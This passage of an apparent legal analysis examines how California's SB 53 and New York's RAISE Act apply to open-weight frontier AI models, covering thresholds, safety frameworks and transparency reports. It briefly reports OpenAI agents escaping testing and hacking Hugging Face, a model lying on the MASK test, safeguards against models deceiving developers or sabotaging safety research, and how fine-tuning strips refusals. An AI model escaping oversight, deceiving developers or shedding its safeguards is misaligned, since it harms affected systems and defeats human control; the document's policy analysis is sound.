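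Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would require legislation. Curl writes that California's Department of Technology can update the definition, but the statute only allows it to recommend a change. New York's regulator may write rules to implement its law and could use them to explain how it will treat fine-tuners, as long as the rules stay within the statutory definition.

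### Distilled models

New York has dropped its special rule for distilled models, so a distilled model is now covered only if it meets the general definition of a frontier model. Few will meet it through their own training, since saving computing power is one of the main reasons to distil. MultiState goes further and says the New York law does not cover distilled models.

Whether the teacher model's training counts towards the student's total depends on how the developer makes the student. If the developer starts with fresh weights and trains them on the teacher's answers, the student has its own original training run, separate from the teacher's. If the developer starts with the teacher's weights and removes some of them, it is modifying a preceding model, and the teacher's computing should count. The original model's computing should also count for copies compressed to fit on smaller machines,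 because storing each weight in fewer bits doesn't reduce the computing used to train it.

The important case for open weights is a company that trains a very large teacher model, keeps it private, and publishes a student model trained on its answers. The teacher is a frontier model, so a large developer must cover it in its framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using it internally. But the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on either model, because it never deploys the teacher and the student is below the computing threshold. The public could then download much of the teacher's ability without the company having to publish a risk assessment of either model. Curl suggests that regulators may therefore need to count the teacher's computing, but acknowledges that this computing would be hard to trace.

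Tracing would be hardest when the student's developer is unaffiliated with the teacher's. Someone who trains an open model on answers bought from a rival's service cannot know how much computing the rival used. A rule limited to teachers made by the developer or its affiliates would avoid this problem and still close the most obvious route around the threshold.

### Companies that only host a model

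Many people use open-weight models through companies that host copies. Muse Spark Open was available on its release day through several such companies, including Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI, and people could download the weights through services run by Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft.

A company that only hosts or distributes a model is not a frontier developer because it has not trained the model, as Davis Wright Tremaine also concludes. A company that rents out the machines on which someone else trains a model isn't its developer either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts both laws with SB 1047, which would also have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors. Excluding hosts is awkward for open-weight models because the developer has the legal duties, but only the host can see the traffic and block a user.

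The laws are less clear about a cloud company that has trained its own frontier model and also offers other developers' models. The company is a frontier developer, and when it puts another developer's frontier model on its platform, it makes that model available to third parties. Both laws require "a frontier developer" to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and neither expressly limits this to models it developed. Read literally, they would require the cloud company to publish a report on its competitor's model. But the required contents suggest that the duty is meant for the company that made the model, since they include the model's release date and intended uses and, for a large developer, assessments made under its own framework. A regulator would probably accept the original developer's report, but New York could remove the doubt with a sentence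 in its rules.

In New York, only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, but the penalty clause in the New York State Assembly's bill refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without one. The bill doesn't define a large frontier model. The clause penalizes the lack of a filing "as required by this section". A company that only hosts models has nothing to file, so it should not face the penalty.

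### The revenue test

The $500 million test applies to gross revenue from any business, not just AI, and neither law limits it to sales in the state. A developer can therefore meet the test even if it gives its models away, as open-weight developers often do. Meta's advertising and Alibaba's online shops put both companies far above $500 million, whatever they earn from their models.

An affiliate's revenue counts towards a developer's total, which can move the developer into the higher tier. Affiliation depends on control, which neither law defines. DeepSeek, for example, shares a founder with the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, and if the same person controls both, the fund's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's total. A large company that holds a minority stake in a start-up without controlling it is not an affiliate, so the start-up can accept the investment and stay in the lower tier.

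A developer with modest sales could train a frontier model with investors' money and fall in the lower tier. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 of them. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that lawmakers widened this tier when they raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million.

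Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company can also drop out of the upper tier. If its revenue falls below $500 million in 2027, its duty to maintain a framework ends in January 2028. Any weights it published before then would remain in circulation.

### Developers outside the two states

Neither law exempts foreign developers. The Chinese models in the table are not covered because they fall below the compute threshold, and their developers' location would matter only if a later model crossed it.

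Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, so it may apply beyond California. California courts generally presume that the Legislature does not mean to regulate conduct wholly outside the state. A company in Hangzhou that posts weights on a public site could rely on that presumption for the training, but less easily for the release, because anyone in California can download the model.

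New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company that hosts its model can try to avoid coverage by refusing customers in New York. A developer that publishes weights has much less control over whether the law applies, because the clause does not specify who must be operating the model. On a literal reading, the law covers a model if even one person runs a downloaded copy on a machine in Buffalo, even if the licence forbids use in New York.

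A developer could object that this makes its obligations depend on what strangers do, and that "operating" should mean operation by the developer or with its consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary is closer to that view because it describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. The dispute would not matter for most open-weight releases, because posting weights on a site that New Yorkers can use makes the model available to them, which is probably deployment "in part" in the state.

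The RAISE Act's territorial scope could matter for a developer that blocks New York addresses and bans use in the state. The disclosure requirement is narrower than the scope clause, because it applies only when a large frontier developer itself develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A copy that somebody else brought into the state would not trigger that requirement, but it might still trigger the duty to report incidents, which applies to every frontier developer and has no separate territorial limit.

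MultiState suggests that the scope clause could also help defend the law against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade across their borders. SB 53 lacks that protection, so a foreign developer might have a stronger objection to California's law, although it would first have to show that compliance imposes a real burden on interstate or foreign trade.

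### The review of the definitions

California's Department of Technology must make recommendations on the definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited comments on all three definitions until 1 June 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August, and the department does not appear to have published its recommendations by early December.

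The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training whether they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first criterion because developers plan their computing in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. With open weights, anyone can count the total and active parameters, which is half of what an outsider needs to estimate training compute. The number of training tokens and the amount of reinforcement learning remain private unless the developer discloses them. Requiring developers to disclose their total training compute would help regulators more than changing the threshold.

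Lowering the threshold is the simplest option, and the EU's AI Act sets a precedent by using 10^25, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. At that level, Llama 3.1 405B would be a frontier model, while the three Chinese models in the table would still fall short on pretraining alone. Muse Spark Open would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion pretraining tokens, close to what Alibaba reported for Qwen3, so a moderate amount of reinforcement learning could determine whether it qualifies. A lower threshold would also cover more small developers, but those with under $500 million in revenue would have only the basic duties.

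According to the Future of Privacy Forum and the Assembly committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with recommendations to the Legislature. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the design choices California faces as it implements the law. Without new legislation, officials can make that choice only by interpreting unclear terms, such as "the person has used".

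Pressure for broader legislation is growing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the company's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. On 18 November California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations under a separate executive order. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include baseline standards for all AI companies and state authority to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the Legislature adopted the baseline standards as described, an open-weight developer could no longer rely on the 10^26 threshold to stay outside California's rules. A shutdown order would still apply only to copies the developer runs itself,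 unless lawmakers extended it to hosts and other holders of the weights.

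## What must a safety framework say when the developer plans to give the weights away?

A large frontier developer must cover the same ten matters in its framework whether it hosts its models or publishes their weights. But publishing the weights changes what a sensible framework contains, because the developer can't carry out some protocols once others have copies.

### The ten matters

The lists in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* match item for item.

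| What the framework must cover | What changes when the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating national, international and industry standards | Nothing |
| 2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them | The thresholds can stay the same, but the assessment must be right before release |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on the assessments | Only mitigations built into the weights travel with the copies |
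| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | The developer can't reverse a decision to publish |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Outside testers must finish before release to affect it |
| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report | Little, since this concerns the developer's own new versions |
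| 7. Securing unreleased weights against theft and tampering | The duty ends for the published weights |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The duty continues, but the developer has no logs and can't switch copies off |
| 9. Internal governance to make sure all this happens | Nothing |
| 10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use | Nothing |

A company that hosts its model can launch it to a few customers, watch what they do and tighten its filters if an assessment proves too optimistic. An open-weight developer can do this only by hosting the model before releasing the weights. Even then, the evidence comes from a model with filters, not from the bare weights people will download.

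To learn what a downloader could do, outside testers need the weights or at least permission to fine-tune the model. Neither law requires the developer to use outside testers, and a Californian framework might satisfy the fifth item by explaining why the developer uses none.

Until release, the cybersecurity duty matters as much for an open model as for a closed one. It matters more for preventing tampering, because if an intruder alters the weights just before publication, everyone who downloads them gets the altered model. The developer may also withhold some weights, such as those of a version from before safety training or a larger model that it used as a teacher. The framework must still cover these if they belong to a frontier model.

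An honest plan for responding to incidents is harder to write. After release, the developer can watch for public reports, offer a contact address, ask hosting companies to block a dangerous use, take down its own download page and fix the next version. A framework that describes these steps is modest but accurate. If the developer reuses the text of a hosted service's framework and promises to suspend offending accounts, it makes a promise it can't keep for downloaded copies.

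New York's governor recognised part of this problem when signing the RAISE Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the signing memo, under which a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The 2026 text omits that sentence but doesn't stop a developer from stating what it doesn't know.

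In September 2026, Governor Hochul said New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An open-weight developer could not truthfully promise a kill switch for downloaded copies, and it isn't clear that the new AI office's current rulemaking power allows it to order a technical safeguard.

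### Why a voluntary promise becomes binding

Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that developers only have to describe "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The developer chooses its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them.

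Both laws may require a framework to have some minimum content, because they define it as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document saying only that the company publishes all its weights and takes no precautions would contain no such protocols, so it arguably wouldn't be a framework. However, the committee's use of the word "whether" suggests that there is no minimum. No court has decided how much a framework must contain.

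A large developer must "comply with" the framework it publishes, and both states can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. A company may leave out a commitment such as "we will not release the weights of a model above our high-risk threshold", but if it includes one, it must keep it for as long as it stays in the framework.

Commentators disagree about how much this achieves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare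 our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. An open-weight developer that bars itself from publishing models above a threshold would put its testers under similar pressure.

A public dispute over the duty to comply began in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's release report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. According to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that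 could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

A company that loses such an argument over a hosted model can add the missing safeguard, but it can't add one to weights people have already downloaded. An open-weight developer therefore has more reason to settle what its framework means before release.

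A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but it can still be disputed. Gallagher describes a framework that xAI published in August 2025, which barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to models designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If a large developer did the same today with a frontier model, the attorney general could ask a court whether the framework contained any such exception.

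A company can also keep its more demanding promises out of the binding document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy that it calls voluntary. Gallagher considers the compliance document "significantly thinner" and notes that it attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers. An open-weight developer could put its promise to withhold dangerous weights in a voluntary policy. The attorney general might make the plausible but untested argument that both documents belong to the framework, because the statute defines a framework by its contents rather than its title.

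### Opening a model after promising to guard it

Suppose a company's framework sets a threshold for models that can give expert-level help with biological weapons. For any model above that threshold, the company promises to filter requests and answers on its servers and to monitor accounts for suspicious use. In March it launches such a model as a hosted service and keeps both promises. In September it decides to publish the weights.

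A developer's filters and monitoring won't protect downloaded copies of its model. If the developer promised these safeguards "whenever we deploy" a model above the threshold, it breaks that promise by releasing the weights, because a public download is a deployment. If it promised them only "on our hosted service", it can publish the weights without breaking that promise, as long as it keeps the safeguards running there.

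The framework must cover mitigations for the company's frontier models, but the narrower wording does not explain how the company mitigates the risk from downloaded copies. The attorney general could argue that the framework is incomplete. The company might also mislead people if it kept saying that its filters control the model's biological risk.

The company could have avoided this by including a rule for open releases from the start. The rule might allow it to publish weights only if the model stays below the threshold with all server-side safeguards removed. It would also specify who decides and which test results that person must see. Under this rule, the company could host the model but not publish it.

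If the company wants to release the weights anyway, it must first change the framework. Both laws require a large developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't define the term. New York's law doesn't define it either, but dropping the main safeguards for a whole kind of release would surely qualify.

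The 30 days seem to run from the change, and the company may act on the change without waiting. Suppose it adopts the new rule on 1 September, releases the weights on 2 September and publishes the new framework on 30 September. The company would say it complied with the framework in force on the day of release and published the change on time. The attorney general could reply that the company must comply with the framework it has published, which on 2 September was still the old one.

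The attorney general's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by pointing to a change it had adopted privately the day before. But the text doesn't rule out the company's reading, which gives developers a grace period. A careful company would adopt the change, publish it with the justification and only then release the weights. If it released the weights first, changing the framework afterwards would not cure the breach.

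Neither law sets a standard for the justification or requires a regulator to approve it. The company could write that it wants to keep up with competitors that have published similar models. Anthropic says that SB 53 prevents companies from abandoning commitments "quietly", while Gallagher complains that nothing stops companies from weakening them. Both are right about the law. This is a significant gap for open weights because the company could relax its rule for one release and restore it the next month, but copies of the weights would remain in circulation.

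### Testing what downloaders could make

In recent research, modest fine-tuning has usually removed the refusals that developers train into a model's weights. Methods designed to resist this have made removal harder but have not reliably prevented it. Assessing only the original model may therefore miss much of the risk of an open release.

To test for this, a developer could train away the refusals as an attacker would, fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject, connect it to ordinary software tools and repeat the capability tests. If the altered version crosses the threshold and the original does not, the developer can't rely on the original's result when deciding whether to release the weights. The developer also has to decide how capable an attacker to imitate, because a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars and a well-funded team with specialist data could produce very different models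 from the same download.

Neither law expressly requires a developer to test modified versions of its model. The best argument for including such tests in an assessment is that the laws' definitions cover foreseeable risk from making a model available for modification. Since people routinely fine-tune open weights, a developer can foresee that some will remove the model's refusals.

A framework that provides only for tests of the unmodified model is probably poor but lawful, as far as its contents go. New York's 2025 text required developers to test for the effects of modification, but lawmakers dropped this when they rewrote the law. Both laws also leave the choice of assessment methods to developers.

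The ban on false statements may matter more here. If a developer tests only the version that refuses dangerous requests and announces that its open release poses no catastrophic risk, the attorney general could call the statement misleading. The good-faith exception would be hard to invoke if the developer's staff knew how easily users could remove the refusals.

A framework may also allow a release because a rival's downloadable model already has the same dangerous ability, and neither law forbids this. But the exclusion for public information doesn't cover rival models, so the developer should describe the risk and give the rival's model as its reason for accepting it, rather than conclude that there is no risk.

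### Detail, redactions and the yearly review

New York words its framework requirement more strictly than California does, adding "in detail" and using "handles" instead of "approaches". Some law firms leave out this difference. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the two states' language as the same, and Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks identical.

A developer might write that it "considers the irreversibility of open release when deciding whether to deploy". This describes an approach, so it might be enough in California. New York's regulator could reasonably ask which tests the developer runs, what result would stop a release and who can overrule it. A developer covered by both laws can publish one document that meets New York's standard. The New York office may also make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks, according to the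 New York State Assembly's bill.

Developers may redact a published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without compromising what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

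An open-weight developer would struggle to claim the model's size or internal structure as a trade secret, since anyone can inspect the published file. It could more easily claim its training data and methods, which the weights don't readily reveal. The developer may have a good public safety reason to redact the exact method its testers used to remove the model's refusals. Hiding the fact that they succeeded would be harder to justify, because readers need to know that to judge the decision to publish.

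A redacted promise is still part of the framework, so the developer must keep it, even though the public can't check whether it has. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the 2025 RAISE text would have required developers to make unredacted protocols available to state officials. Neither current law expressly requires this, so the attorney general would presumably have to obtain them through an investigation.

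A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end with no changes. If the developer published its framework on 1 January 2026, its first review is due by the end of the year. The review is a natural time for an open-weight developer to check whether people have found cheaper ways to remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities, but the laws don't require it to retest every model it has published.

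### Internal-use summaries before release

Some duties apply before an open-weight developer releases a model, during the period when usually only the company can use it. ML Strategies notes that both laws also cover frontier models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless another schedule applies. If it finishes training a model in January, uses it to write code and publishes the weights in July, it could owe two summaries before anyone can download the model.

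A company's framework must describe how it assesses internal-use risk, and the company must do what the framework describes. If the framework provides for an assessment before internal use and the company skips it, the company violates its own framework, even though the words "any assessment" might suggest that a company with no assessment has nothing to send.

Neither law defines internal use. The item on deployment decisions refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the item on internal risk and the duty to send summaries omit that word, so lighter use may count under them. Internal use can carry considerable risk. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

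The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased research model. For an evaluation, OpenAI had turned off the agents' usual safeguards against high-risk cyber activity. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its framework's safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

OpenAI later requested changes to SB 53, including a duty to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An open-weight developer could meet such a duty just as well as a closed-weight developer, since it still controls the model at that stage. An executive at an AI control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost would fall more heavily on smaller developers.

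The public doesn't see the summaries, which both states exempt from public records requests. In California, companies submit them through a confidential portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, according to the New York State Senate. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), expressly allows officials to pass on incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention these summaries. From the summaries, officials in either state could learn of a dangerous ability months before an open release, though neither law would let them block the release.

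### Models that are already public

Neither law specifies whether a framework still binds the developer for a model whose weights are already public. For example, it is unclear whether a company that promised to retest all its models every six months and warn users of new dangers may stop doing both for a model a year after publishing its weights.

The attorney general could argue that the company has broken its framework. The framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for published ones. The item on cybersecurity covers only unreleased weights, which suggests that lawmakers limited a duty to the period before release when they wanted to. The item on incidents has no such limit. The final version of SB 53 also dropped the draft's qualification about models under the developer's control.

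The company could reply that "its" models are the ones it still controls. Most of the framework concerns decisions the company makes before deployment, and it can't apply new mitigations to copies that other people hold. If the framework bound the company indefinitely, it might have to keep testing an obsolete model for years because a few people still ran it.

The attorney general's reading fits the text better and is less burdensome than the company suggests. It requires only what the company has promised, and the company can retest a published model and issue warnings without controlling anyone's copy. If the company later changes its framework, the new version should govern its conduct afterward, but the version in force at release should determine whether the release was allowed. A developer can avoid most of this dispute by stating in the framework which commitments end at release and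 which continue. It can also drop a continuing commitment later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

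## What must be published when the weights are released, and when?

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so the report for an open-weight release must be online by the time the weights are. The list of required contents is short and mostly easy to apply to a downloadable model. It is harder to tell which releases need a report, because neither law defines "new" or "substantially modified".

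### The seven basic items

Both laws require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to provide the same seven pieces of information. California's list is in Counsel Stack, and New York's is in Public.Law.

| Required item | What it means for downloadable weights |
|---|---|
| The developer's website | People who got their copy elsewhere can trace it to its source, if the report travels with the copy |
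| A way for a person to contact the developer | It has to work for users the developer has never met |
| The model's release date | Normally the day the developer uploads the weights |
| Supported languages | Those of the original model, since users can train it in others |
| Supported kinds of output, such as text or images | Those of the original model |
| Intended uses | What the developer had in mind, though it can't hold downloaders to it by technical means |
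| Generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | The licence and any separate policy on acceptable use |

The contact mechanism must be open to any "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Someone who copied the weights from a colleague's drive could use a public email address, but not a support form open only to paying customers. Neither law requires the developer to reply.

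If the developer hosted the model before publishing its weights, the model has two possible release dates. The laws don't specify which to give, so it makes sense to give both.

Restrictions on use can be hard to state. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Alibaba's Qwen models have permissive licences, but Alibaba also has a usage policy that neither the licences nor the models' documentation mentions.

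A developer that did this with a frontier model would have to list the policy in its transparency report, because a policy for all users is a generally applicable restriction. But listing the policy doesn't make it enforceable. As Chae and colleagues explain, the Apache licence grants broad rights that leave little room for limits on use, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Readers of the report could easily overestimate the developer's legal power to stop misuse.

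### What large developers must add

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model.

How much the public learns from the report about an open release depends on the developer's framework. If the framework provides for tests only on the unmodified model, the developer has no results to report for versions without refusals. If it requires testers to train away the refusals and repeat the tests, the report must summarise the results.

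A developer that used no outside evaluators should say so. If it did use them, readers would want to know whether the evaluators could fine-tune the weights or only send requests through an interface, but the laws don't expressly require that detail. The other steps taken under the developer's framework might include applying a special rule for open releases, if the framework has one.

Summaries are enough when the weights are released, so the full test reports can come later. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, for example, it put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". For a frontier model, publishing the full report later would be lawful if the model card already contained the required summaries.

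### Where to publish the report

Open-weight developers usually release the weights with a model card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and test results. Both laws accept a model card if it contains the required information. They accept a system card, a similar document that often also covers the safeguards around a model, on the same condition.

Publishing the model card only on a platform such as Hugging Face, GitHub or ModelScope may not be enough, because the developer must publish the information "clearly and conspicuously" on "its internet website". Many people read model cards on such platforms, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these platforms as the places where oversight actually happens. A developer could argue that its own page on a platform counts as its website, and that the clause accepting model cards doesn't mention a location.

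The attorney general could answer that this clause lets a developer use a longer document but doesn't let it publish on another site instead of its own. That seems the better reading. The website requirement and the deadline are in the same paragraph, so if a model card excused the developer from one, it would also excuse the developer from the other, and a card published a year late would comply. A developer can avoid the dispute by posting a copy of the card on its own site.

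### The deadline

The report is due "before, or concurrently with," deployment. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* notes that the deadline is the same for large and small developers. Neither law requires a developer to wait between publishing the report and releasing the model, so it can do both at the same time.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step before an open release is more important because the release is irreversible. The transparency report is the last required disclosure that could inform the decision to release, yet outsiders may have no time to read it before then. If a biologist finds a serious error in the risk assessment a day after release, the developer can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

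The deadline still has some value. The developer must finish writing up the assessments before the release, and a cloud company can read the report before deciding whether to host the model.

Developers can also do more than the laws require. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends giving auditors full access before release and then releasing the model to progressively larger groups. A stage that is mainly for evaluation isn't deployment, so it doesn't require a report. The report is due at the first stage in which outsiders receive the model mainly to use it, even if only a few receive it.

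### Publishing the weights of a hosted model

A company might launch a frontier model as a paid service in February, with a transparency report, and publish the same weights in August. Whether it owes another report depends on whether the model is still "new".

Neither state appears to have issued guidance on this. The California Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions doesn't cover the word. New York's regulator could settle the question there because it may adopt rules "as needed", as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

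The company would argue that it deployed the model in February, when customers could first use it, and that the model has not changed since. The attorney general could reply that copying and modifying are separate purposes in the definition of "deploy". Nobody outside the company could do either until August, so the model is new to the public in the ways that matter most for an open release.

The February report may also be a poor guide to the risks of the August release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), for example, found that a hosted model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before mitigation, and based the decision to release it on several layers of mitigation. Someone deciding whether weights are safe to publish needs to know which of those layers would remain in a downloaded copy.

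The company's reading fits the text better, however. Mayer Brown (2025) restates the trigger as making a new or substantially modified frontier model available, where "new" describes the model rather than the kind of access. SB 53 also lacks the broader wording of an earlier California law on training data. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, that law requires documentation before "each time" a developer makes a generative AI system publicly available.

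On this reading, the company may still have to review the risks. A large developer's framework must cover how it reviews assessments and mitigations when it decides "to deploy a frontier model", whether or not the model is new. The company must therefore carry out any review its framework requires before publishing the weights, but it doesn't have to publish the result. That is a serious gap, because the public would have a report on the earlier, reversible release but none on the release of the weights, which the company can't undo.

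The gap is even wider for a model that the company first hosted before the laws took effect. A company that launched a hosted model in 2025 and published its weights in 2027 would never have to publish a transparency report on it. A court might avoid this result by treating a model as new until its developer has reported on it. California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally would support that reading, but it would stretch the ordinary meaning of "new".

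The company can't rely on the earlier service if only its own staff or outside evaluators used the model, because neither use counts as deployment. It would also have to show that the weights match the version it reported on. Companies often update hosted models, so the version the company publishes in August may differ from the one customers used in February.

### Adding safety training before release

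A developer may instead train the hosted model further before publishing its weights, so that it refuses dangerous requests more often. Meta did this with Muse Spark Open. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, says the extra training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without a hosted system's safeguards. After such training, the developer of a frontier model must publish a new report only if the result is "substantially modified".

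The developer could argue that the model isn't substantially modified. It has the same knowledge and skills as before, and the extra training may have taken a tiny fraction of the original computing. Both laws also require large developers to explain when a model is modified "enough" to trigger disclosure, which implies that some changes are too small. If every round of fine-tuning counted, the word "substantially" would have no effect.

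The attorney general could point to the rule for counting training compute, which refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The word "other" suggests that fine-tuning is itself a material modification. The developer could answer that this rule is about counting compute, and that lawmakers chose a different word for the reporting duty.

California's training-data law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court could borrow this definition when interpreting SB 53, although SB 53 doesn't refer to it. The effect of the training would then matter more than the amount.

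The case for a new report is strong when the developer relies on the extra training to justify the release. The developer can hardly claim both that the training makes the model safe enough to publish and that the change is insubstantial. The laws cover substantial modifications whether they raise or lower risk, so it doesn't matter that the training was meant to reduce risk. The old results also come from a model that refused different requests, so they can't show whether the new training worked.

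This gives developers an odd incentive to publish a hosted model's weights unchanged, because doing so probably doesn't require a new report, while improving the model's refusals first probably does. New York's regulator could remove the difference with a rule that treats the first public release of a model's weights as the deployment of a new model, though a developer might challenge the rule as exceeding the statute.

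### Later checkpoints and compressed copies

Developers often upload more versions after the original release, including later checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at particular points in training). A checkpoint that has had months of reinforcement learning and is much better at finding security holes is probably substantially modified, while a version that fixes a formatting error in the model's answers probably isn't.

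The laws don't specify which earlier version to compare a checkpoint with. If a developer uploads a slightly better version every month for a year, each may differ little from the one before, but the twelfth may be far more capable than the original. Comparing each version with the last one that had a transparency report would prevent a developer from avoiding the duty to publish a new one by releasing many small updates. It also fits the purpose of the report, which is to describe the model that people can get.

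A developer might first publish a model trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and later publish the older base model it was made from. The base model is arguably a new frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and nobody outside the company has had it before. It isn't a modified version of the released model, because it came first. A report would be useful because the base model may never have learned to refuse anything.

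A compressed copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, normally behaves much like the original, perhaps slightly worse. The attorney general could argue that the change is substantial because it alters nearly every stored number and lets many more people run the model at home. The developer has the better argument, that "substantially modified" refers to the model itself and not to how many people can run it. But if compression noticeably weakened the model's refusals, the original report would no longer describe the copy accurately, and the case for a new report would be much stronger.

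A developer that plans to publish a model in several sizes or formats can cover them all in its original report. It doesn't need to report on compressed copies that unrelated users make and upload, because it isn't deploying them.

### Weights released before the laws took effect

A developer may have released weights before the law took effect (1 January 2026 in California, 1 January 2027 in New York) and kept them available on its page. The attorney general could argue that the developer deploys the model every day the weights remain there, because to deploy is to "make" the model "available". On that view, the developer should have published a report when the law took effect.

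The developer has a much stronger argument. The report is due before or when the developer deploys a new model, and these weights were released before that duty existed. A model that people have been downloading for a year is also hard to call new. Courts generally don't apply a statute to past conduct unless lawmakers clearly intended it. California's training-data law makes that intent explicit by covering systems released on or after 1 January 2022, according to the digest on CalMatters. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a similar clause.

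Moving the old file to another hosting site or publishing it under a new licence shouldn't change this, because the model is the same. A substantially modified version would need a report. The developer also must not make false statements about the old model, because that ban applies regardless of when a model came out.

In New York, this question mostly concerns models released during 2026. If a frontier developer released the model in California that year, it already had to publish a report with the same contents under SB 53, and New Yorkers can read that report.

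### The developer's own test for a substantial change

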